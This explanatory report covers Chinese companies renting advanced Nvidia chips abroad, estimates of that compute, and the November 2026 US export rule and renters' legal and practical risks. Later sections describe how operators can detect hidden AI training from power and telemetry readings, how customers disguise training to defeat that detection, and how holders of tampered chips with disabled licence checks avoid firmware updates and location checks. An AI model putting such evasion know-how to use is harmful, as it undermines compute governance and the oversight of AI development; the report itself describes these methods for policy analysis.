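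In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the sale of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each allowance equals roughly 87,500 H100s. Microsoft said the same month that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, to its own data centres in the Emirates. That equals about 19,000 H100s. A US–Emirati framework from May 2025 envisaged far more, reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year. These figures are all limits on imports, not counts of installed chips.

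The Commerce Department made the approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, with BIS checking compliance. US law keeps export licences confidential, so the full terms are not public. Under the May 2025 framework, American companies were to operate data centres in the Emirates and sell cloud services from them, which would give Washington more influence over who uses the chips than it has when a Malaysian company rents them out. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

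The evidence that Chinese companies have rented chips in the Gulf is thin. The Wall Street Journal's 2025 report that developers were taking data to the Middle East gave no example from the Gulf. 정 (2026), in *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, reports that the Emirati company DAMAC has supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing infrastructure, but the only site mentioned is land in Malaysia that DAMAC agreed to buy and then gave up. An Emirati supplier can have servers in other countries, so this does not show that Alibaba used chips in the Emirates. The licence conditions may have kept Chinese customers out, or rentals in the Gulf may have attracted less attention than those in Johor.

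### How much of China's computing power is abroad?

The most detailed public estimate is by Aqib Zakaria, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026. Zakaria added up all of Chinese companies' sources of computing power and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Remote access was the largest source, at about 1,026,000, or 36% of the total. Chinese-made chips supplied about 904,000, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 452,000.

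To estimate the rented part, Zakaria gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes. The range was narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count has been reported, and wide for a ByteDance cluster in Oracle's data centres in Johor, the largest single source of uncertainty. Zakaria based the ranges for sites in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia on tender documents and press reports, then added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A computer repeatedly picked values from all these ranges and added them up, which produced the middle estimate and the spread from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier is the weakest part, because undiscovered rentals cannot be measured directly.

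In a companion article in ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work, and also got about 2.8 million. The two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished. The match gives some support to the total but none to the rented share, since the estimate doesn't cover where companies do the work. Corvino also acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

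A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the government measures at 16 bits, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to Zakaria's count of 1.8 million chips inside China.

IFP published a newer estimate in October 2026. It counted the same four sources and projected them to the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post report.

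| Estimate | Rented abroad (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6–1.8 million) | 2.8 million (range 1.8–4.8 million) | 36% |
| IFP, end of 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22–24% |
| IFP, end of 2027, on trends before the November rule | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

(IFP's share for 2026 is 22% when calculated from the rounded totals, while Garcia Herrero cites 23% and 정 cites 24%.)

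Zakaria and IFP both estimate that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents, but Zakaria's figure is for spring 2026 and IFP's is for the end of the year. If both were right, the rented amount would have stayed flat for most of 2026 while the rest of China's supply doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.6 million. That is hard to reconcile with the deals that ByteDance and Tencent were pursuing, so either Zakaria's figure is too high or IFP's is too low. The two estimates suggest that rented chips make up between a fifth and a third of China's total supply.

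The rented amount could be much larger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts Chinese renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower end more likely. It starts from Epoch AI's data, in which US-headquartered cloud providers hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and then allows for what American AI developers rent. The upper bound is so high because cloud companies don't disclose how much their Chinese customers use. Zakaria asked the four major American providers and got no figures.

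### Which models did companies train abroad?

Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced language models, Qwen and Doubao respectively, mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. Kimi K3 is another example of a model trained in the region only if Kratsios is right about Thailand.

People in the data-centre business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many Chinese companies train models abroad, where the best chips are, and run the finished models in data centres at home, since that takes less powerful hardware. Wallstreetcn carried the article in August 2026. China has plenty of buildings and electricity for this. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 24,000 MW of data-centre capacity there, well above the total for the rest of the Asia-Pacific region.

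During training, the rented chips constantly exchange data with one another inside the same building, while the engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. The delay in signals between China and the data centres is therefore not a convincing reason for Zakaria's doubt that Chinese companies can use the chips for large-scale training. A stronger objection is that the million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites and customers, so no single developer can use them all for one model.

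If companies do most of their advanced training abroad, the rented share of total computing power understates how much they depend on renting. Two developers' difficulties since the November rule took effect also suggest that this dependence is greater than the share indicates. Z.AI has had trouble developing GLM-5.5, a model it had planned to release that month, according to Reuters reporting that 정 summarizes. Moonshot expects that losing access to computing power abroad would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

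IFP projected 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, assuming that earlier trends would continue, but the supply of new chips has already changed. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia of a temporary halt in shipments.

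## Was the renting legal, and what did the US rule of November 2026 change?

Until 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced AI chips abroad, and operators could rent them out, without breaking US export rules. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power is not an export. The November rule keeps most of that position, but a supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that will rent out a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

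### Why BIS treated renting as lawful

US export rules apply when an item leaves the United States (an export), moves from one foreign country to another (a re-export), or changes user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, but the rules still cover them because the factories use American technology.

A company that rents chips over a network never receives them. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply, that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing fell outside the export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS similarly said that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server if they couldn't download the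 program or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technical information.

Some rentals of AI chips still carried legal risk. BIS warned in a policy statement of 13 May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train a Chinese company's model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reminded operators of the statement a year later. The statement did not affect a company training an ordinary commercial chatbot, unless the supplier knew the model was meant for one of those uses.

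### Attempts to change the position

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule also covered the parameters of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If chips bound for Malaysia had needed a licence, US officials could have asked about an operator's customers before its chips arrived. But the rule never had any practical effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, after protests from the industry and allied governments.

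The House of Representatives took a more direct approach on 12 January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of a controlled item over the internet, even if nobody exports the item. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill's passage partly to the new controls on AI chips, which drew attention to what many people saw as a gap in BIS's powers. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill.

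Three days after the House vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a rule on selling chips to China itself. The bureau now considers licence applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with about the same TPP as an H100, but the Blackwell B200 does not, because its TPP is well over 30,000. Sales to China are also subject to a volume cap of 50%.

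The January rule addressed renting only for chips sold with approval, because a Chinese cloud company could buy H200s legally and then let a blacklisted company use them remotely. The seller has to check that its customer will prevent unauthorised remote access. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the seller must also give BIS a list of intended remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. None of this affected H100s already in Malaysia, but BIS had made controls on remote use a condition of selling a chip, and it used the same method on a larger scale in November.

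Before that, BIS had to close a gap it had created. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even when delivering to a subsidiary in Singapore. When the administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it left unclear whether this older requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips exporters shipped during the year the requirement was in doubt.

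On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published guidance explaining that the older requirement had been in force all along. Holland & Knight (2026) warned exporters not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a blanket safe harbour. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* describes the requirement as one of strict liability, so an exporter can break it without knowing that its customer has a Chinese parent.

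The May guidance covered buying chips but not renting them. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore could not take delivery of Nvidia servers without a licence, but it could still rent the same servers from a Malaysian operator that had bought them. BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. It did not define the term, so operators had to judge for themselves whether they qualified.

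### What triggers the November rule

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS can then revise it. The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers.

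Under the main clause, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review applications case by case.

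In US export law, a supplier has knowledge of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the supplier deliberately avoided finding out, so a server maker can't protect itself by not asking who will use 10,000 chips in Jakarta. The rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. But a supplier that checks carefully and is deceived by a front company would have a defence that it wouldn't have if it sold chips directly to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

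The ultimate-parent test should cover most of the arrangements through which Chinese companies have rented chips. A subsidiary that a Chinese developer registers in Kuala Lumpur still has a parent in China. Tencent and Alibaba are legally Cayman Islands companies, but the test covers them because their headquarters are in Shenzhen and Hangzhou. The rule also counts indirect access, so renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid it. If Datasection's customer is Tencent, as two newspapers reported, a supplier that knows this now needs a licence to send Datasection more chips for Tencent's use. A developer that moved its real headquarters to Singapore would apparently fall outside the test, so there may be disputes about where some companies are actually run.

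The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. Suppose an operator in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer. The operator must get a licence first, even if someone else imported the chips. A company also can't avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign product. Export rules usually exempt foreign goods in which controlled American parts make up only a small share of the value, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption doesn't apply here.

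### How much computing power is "significant"?

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips that count. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. Roughly 300 Blackwell B200s, which count as about 2.5 H100s each, would also reach the threshold. They would fill a little more than four 72-chip racks. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta provide nearly eight times the threshold.

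To see what a customer could do with 760 H100s, start with their speed. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, so dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

Chips don't reach their full speed during training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

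7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

The size of model this can train depends on how much text the developer uses. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of computing power gives the best results with around 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, that gives:

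operations = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(2.3 × 10^24 ÷ 120) ≈ 140 billion parameters

The developer would train this model on about 2.8 trillion tokens. Many developers now prefer to train smaller models on much more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The same number of operations would train a 25-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

A renter just below the threshold could train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best openly available when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same calculating speed at 16 bits but slower connections between chips. A cluster of 760 H100s provides about 18,000 chip-hours a day, so it could do the same job in about five months.

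The threshold is well below what a developer needs to train a leading model from scratch. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations named in the AI Diffusion Rule. The threshold therefore also affects companies that rent a few thousand chips to adapt a model or run one for customers. This seems intentional, since BIS wrote that it wanted to control computing power for both training and running advanced models. But the threshold limits only how much computing power a customer has at one time, so a company could rent 750 H100s for years.

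A company could also rent 750 H100s in each of several places. To stop operators from dividing one large cluster on paper, BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Training one model across several sites would probably link them, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Running copies of a finished model doesn't require the sites to communicate, so a company might spread that work over ten unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

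### The five countries

A separate clause requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Department can add other countries to the list. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for many Middle Eastern countries, including the Gulf states, leaving them in much the same position as before the AI Diffusion Rule.

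The country clause is simpler for suppliers than the main clause because it doesn't depend on knowledge or a threshold. A supplier now needs a licence to provide a Malaysian bank with 50 H100s for the bank's own use. Only the main clause applies in Japan, Australia and Finland, where Chinese companies also use data centres.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country clause. The exporter must file monthly reports to use the exemption, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). American cloud companies can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, which gives them an advantage over local operators. But they can't rent the chips to Chinese developers, because they are still subject to the main clause.

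The table compares the legal position before and after the rule for an order of 1,000 H100s, assuming that the supplier knows who will use the chips and that the purpose is commercial AI development.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | Licence needed, though this was unclear from May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence needed |
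| Sale to a Malaysian operator that rents the chips to a Chinese developer | No licence | Licence needed because of both the country and the customer |
| Sale to a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence needed because of the country |
| Sale to a Japanese operator that rents the chips to a Chinese developer | No licence | Licence needed because of the customer |
| Sale to a Japanese operator with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence |
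| Shipment to an American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports |

The rule doesn't seem to cover chips inside the United States. Nvidia doesn't export anything when it sells servers to a data centre in Virginia, and an in-country transfer by definition takes place in a foreign country. If that reading is right, a Chinese company can still rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under the new clauses. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, because it would regulate remote use.

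### Recommendation systems and existing services

The main clause exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on such software. It may be difficult to enforce, however, because chips used to rank videos can train a language model later the same day. An operator would have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

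Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Many existing rentals could therefore lawfully go on as of early December 2026, although some Chinese customers had already begun moving their spending elsewhere. Shipments that were on their way when the rule took effect can qualify for a separate 30-day grace period.

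The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says an operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". The operator could therefore lose access to new American chips, which could be worse than a fine if it replaces its hardware every few years. An intermediary with a single Chinese customer and no plans to buy more chips would have less to lose. BIS also threatens import restrictions or tighter licensing for governments that tolerate evasion.

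### Did BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's rules, allows the government to control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. Critics of BIS's authority can argue that computing power is a service and not an item, and that BIS accepted this in 2009 and 2014. They can also argue that if BIS already had the power to control remote access, the House wouldn't have needed to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill granting that power.

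BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A supplier already needed a licence to send the chips to a Chinese company, and the rule extends a similar requirement to chips that a Chinese company will use remotely. The licence still covers the chip, not the computing service. Export rules have long worked this way for other dangerous uses. For example, a company may need a licence to ship an ordinary pump if it knows the buyer will use it in a chemical weapons plant.

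This defence is convincing for new shipments, because a chip crosses a border and BIS is only attaching a condition to that export. It is weaker for chips already in a data centre, because no hardware moves when an operator in Johor signs a contract with a Chinese developer. BIS has to treat the new contract as an in-country transfer, on the grounds that the use of the chips has changed. That is hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, under which providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the export rules. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the older position considerably but doesn't entirely overturn it.

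The dispute may not reach a court soon. Under the 2018 Act, companies can't challenge BIS's decisions on most of the usual grounds for suing a federal agency, and an operator that sues BIS still needs its approval for the next shipment of chips. BIS can also use the threat of future restrictions to put pressure on existing rentals without first proving that they are illegal. A law from Congress would settle the question of authority more securely than another rule.

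The rule has also drawn criticism over who wrote it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), says that the National Security Council and the Treasury drafted the text and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Outside drafting is unusual, but it doesn't by itself make the rule invalid, since BIS issued the rule under its own name.

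### Were the earlier rentals legal after all?

In the November rule, BIS also commented on the legality of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable" and advises operators to consider their enforcement risk. If some of those projects were already illegal, operators could face penalties for deals that they and their lawyers had thought were lawful.

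BIS's best argument may depend on the word "for". In both the May guidance and the November rule, BIS describes the older licence requirement as covering chips "for" companies headquartered in China, not just chips delivered to them. Indosat reportedly bought its 32 racks only after it had secured INF Tech as a customer, so BIS could argue that the chips were for INF Tech from the beginning, even though Indosat owned them. The argument would not work against a general cloud company that bought chips for many customers and later rented some to a Chinese customer.

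There are good reasons to doubt even the narrower version. Companies relied on two official opinions that renting out computing power was not an export, and BIS had not withdrawn them. The bureau also describes the November restrictions as new, which suggests that the older requirement did not cover such rentals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole* (2026) as a step against "loopholes China has been exploiting for years". The word "loopholes" implies that companies were avoiding the law's purpose without breaking the law.

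## What risks does a company take by renting abroad?

A company that rents chips abroad can lose access to them because of something another company did. The operator can cancel the contract, Nvidia can stop supplying the operator, and a government can act against the operator or Nvidia. The operator also keeps records of what the renter uses and controls the machines that hold the renter's data and models. The renter has to deal with US penalties and with China's rules on sending data abroad. Tampering with governed chips at home avoids some of these risks but adds others.

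### Being cut off

When Oracle cancelled Tencent's contract in November 2026, Tencent may have had to recover a prepayment of about $2.1 billion. A developer that loses its chips partway through training can resume from a saved copy of the unfinished model, because training programs save one regularly. But it needs a similar cluster somewhere else, and few operators have thousands of advanced chips idle.

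Nvidia can cut off a renter indirectly, by limiting what it sells to the operator. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper's five sources said that the condition applies only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff gave it verbally (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Udinmwen describes the 51% as a share of revenue, which would usually be about the same. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Without written terms, an operator can't be sure how Nvidia will count a Singaporean customer with a Chinese parent.

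The condition also ties a Chinese customer's growth to its operator's other business. An operator that rents 10,000 chips to Chinese customers would need non-Chinese customers for about 10,400 more at the same price:

10,000 × 51 ÷ 49 ≈ 10,400

Lenders may stop some data centres from opening. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding. Within a week of the November rule taking effect, an anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule.

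Nobody can cut off a company's access to tampered chips in its own building by cancelling a rental contract. If the company has disabled the licence check, the chips can also keep running after their operating licence expires. It may still have trouble getting more chips, because it can't openly order from Nvidia.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, lost its chip supplier in 2025 and its access to American goods in 2026, and it may now lose its space in Malaysian data centres. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, 46 times what Indosat reportedly paid for INF Tech's racks in Jakarta, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

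US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. A joint statement from the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the sequence of events. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's investigation was also still open in late November 2026.

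Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. On 12 November it announced that it had hired an American law firm to make an inventory of its chips. The inventory could help settle the smuggling question, since chips still in the data centres haven't gone to China. It wouldn't show who had been using them remotely, but US rules generally allowed such use at the time.

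BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its blacklist, the Entity List, on 23 November. As Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't say that any had occurred. BIS can therefore cut off an operator long before prosecutors prove anything. Suppliers now need a licence to provide the seven companies with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and BIS will presumably refuse it. Liang notes that even spare parts may be harder to get.

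One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. It had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the conglomerate YTL.

Megaspeed's customers would have found it hard to predict when the US would blacklist the company. BIS had added no one to its blacklist since October 2025, and the administration had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a dispute with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The administration blacklisted Megaspeed after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive put the company in the news and Treasury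 Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly about the delay. Checking an operator's paperwork doesn't protect a renter against that kind of pressure.

Malaysia responded on 24 November. Its trade ministry said that the country's investment authority would notify all data-centre operators of the listing and advise them not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry's statement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, uses the word "advising", so this is not an order. Operators have a strong reason to follow it anyway, because they need US approval for their next chips. (BIS listed three of the companies under Malaysia, but the ministry recognised only two as Malaysian. The third is Indonesian.)

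The Malaysian advice could do more immediate damage than the American listing. The listing restricts what Megaspeed can buy, but chips that are already installed will keep working as long as they have a building, electricity and cooling. If YTL follows the advice, Alibaba will lose the use of any chips that Speedmatrix still runs for it in Johor, even though Alibaba isn't on the list.

BIS can blacklist a company that holds tampered chips too. Blacklisting would make it harder for the company to buy parts and software, but no foreign provider could switch off the chips in the company's own building.

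### What the operator can see

An operator can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading its code. It knows how many chips the customer rents, of what type and for how long, because it has to send a bill. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies' possible role in AI regulation, explains how to turn these records into an estimate of the total computing done:

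operations = number of chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed used

Take the Chinese developer that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. If these held 2,400 H100s, and the developer used them for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the total would be:

2,400 × 989 × 10^12 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 7.4 × 10^24 operations

That is enough to train a model with about 250 billion parameters, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The operator has to guess the 40%, so the true figure could easily be half as large. The operator also can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones.

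Other records fill in some of the gaps.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer checks | Who signed, who owns the customer, the stated purpose | Who is behind a front company, the real purpose |
| Bills | Type and number of chips, rental time | What the chips were doing |
| Network traffic | How much data came in and went out, how heavily the chips communicated | What encrypted files contain, anything carried in on hard drives |
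| Power and chip readings | Whether the chips were probably training a model | Which model, on what data, for what use |

Suppose a customer runs 2,400 chips almost continuously for three months and then sends a 400-gigabyte file to China. The operator can reasonably guess that the file is a trained model with around 200 billion parameters, but can't tell how good the model is or what the customer will do with it.

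Power readings can reveal that chips are training a model, because their electricity use rises and falls with each training step as they process a batch of data, exchange results and update the model's parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current flowing to AI chips while they ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training from everything else with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. The parameter update was especially easy to recognise.

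A customer can try to disguise its training as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of making training look like running a finished model, and their detection method withstood many of these attempts but not all, according to a summary in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). It would be cheaper for an operator to use the readings that the chips already produce. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and 59 other jobs for comparison. Readings taken once a second can identify training with 98.2% accuracy, but this falls to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised jobs, and the low end of that range is no better than guessing.

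Such methods also help a government that doesn't trust the operator. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* models a meter outside the operator's control that measures the electricity going into a whole data centre. In the model, the meter can detect training in which all the chips work in step, without access to the chips, and hiding that training is expensive. But the data centre is simulated, and power readings from a real one with dozens of tenants would probably be messier.

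It is unclear how closely operators monitor their customers. None of the major cloud companies publishes exactly how it measures customers' use for billing. At a colocation site, the landlord can meter the electricity and the network connection but has no access to the tenants' chips. Ansari adds that each company sees only its own customers' activity, so a developer that splits its work evenly among four operators shows each of them only a quarter of it.

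Bills and power readings also do little to show whether a customer qualifies for the November rule's exemption for recommendation systems. An operator may have to ask for the code or take the customer's word.

A company using tampered chips has no operator watching it, which is probably the main attraction if it has something to hide. Infrared imaging, which Ansari mentions, can still find an undeclared data centre by its heat. But the heat doesn't show whose chips are inside, and China has many data centres.

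### Data and models on someone else's machines

Encryption protects a renter's files in transit to the data centre and in storage there. But chips normally have to decrypt data before computing on it, and the operator controls the machines that do this. The H100 and later Nvidia chips offer a mode called confidential computing, which is meant to keep out even the machine's administrator. A Chinese customer who relies on it has to trust an American company's certificates, and the operator still has physical access to the hardware.

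A thief could copy a 400-gigabyte model in less than an hour over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a customer that deletes its files at the end of the rental can't check whether the operator kept a copy. None of the reports on the known rentals describes such a theft, and an operator caught doing it would soon lose its customers.

Governments may be a greater concern than thieves. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require a cloud company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in another country. A Chinese developer renting from Oracle in Johor would therefore be more exposed to such demands than one renting from a purely Malaysian operator.

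A company that runs tampered chips at home keeps its data and models there. But if it bought the chips from someone who had already disabled the mechanism, it is running firmware written by a stranger, possibly a criminal. The company can't use Nvidia's integrity check to show that the firmware is safe, since an altered chip should fail the check.

### Legal penalties

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be $200 million for a purchase the size of INF Tech's racks. In a rental, the supplier and the operator are mainly responsible for getting a licence. But a renter can still be liable if it causes or assists a violation, for example by hiding its Chinese parent from an operator that asks.

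Prosecutors have concentrated on smuggling so far. The Justice Department said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Three of them are accused of conspiring to send AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). US courts can't easily reach a developer whose staff and money are all in China, so blacklisting is a more realistic threat to a renter than prison.

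A company that holds a tampered chip is in a worse legal position than one that rents. A restricted company usually can't get an advanced chip without someone breaking the export rules, and the rules also forbid knowingly using a chip obtained that way. Tampering makes it hard for the company to claim it didn't know. Renting was generally lawful until the November rule took effect, and many existing rentals remain lawful until February 2027.

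### China's rules on sending data abroad

A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia also has to follow China's rules on sending data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, it generally needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before it sends the personal information of more than a million people abroad in a year. For sensitive information, such as medical records, the threshold is 10,000 people. Any amount of "important data", a category that covers matters of national security and the economy, needs an assessment. A company that seriously violates the Personal Information Protection Law can be fined up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's revenue.

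The rules apply to data carried abroad on hard drives as well as to data sent online. Four engineers carried 80 terabytes to Malaysia in 2025, but it isn't publicly known whether that included personal information. Text collected from public websites is usually less of a problem than customers' conversations with a chatbot, which developers value for improving their models. A company can keep those conversations in China and train on them there, using whatever chips it has. ByteDance can also avoid much of the difficulty by using foreign customers' data that never entered China.

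A US investigation could put a renter in breach of either US or Chinese law. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission. If US investigators asked a renter for records proving that it had used the chips for a permitted purpose, it might be unable to provide them.

A company that uses tampered chips in China doesn't have to send any data abroad, but in late 2025 Beijing banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding, as Stan notes. A private company could still use them in its own building.

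### Updates, inspections and repairs

Keeping a tampered chip secret takes continuing effort. A firmware update could restore the mechanism or detect the change, so a careful holder would refuse updates and gradually lose bug fixes and compatibility with newer software. Disconnecting the chip from the internet prevents it from reporting anything, but if chips are subject to regular location checks, a failure to reply is also suspicious. If 2,000 chips sold to a Malaysian company all stopped replying in the same week, investigators would know which company to investigate.

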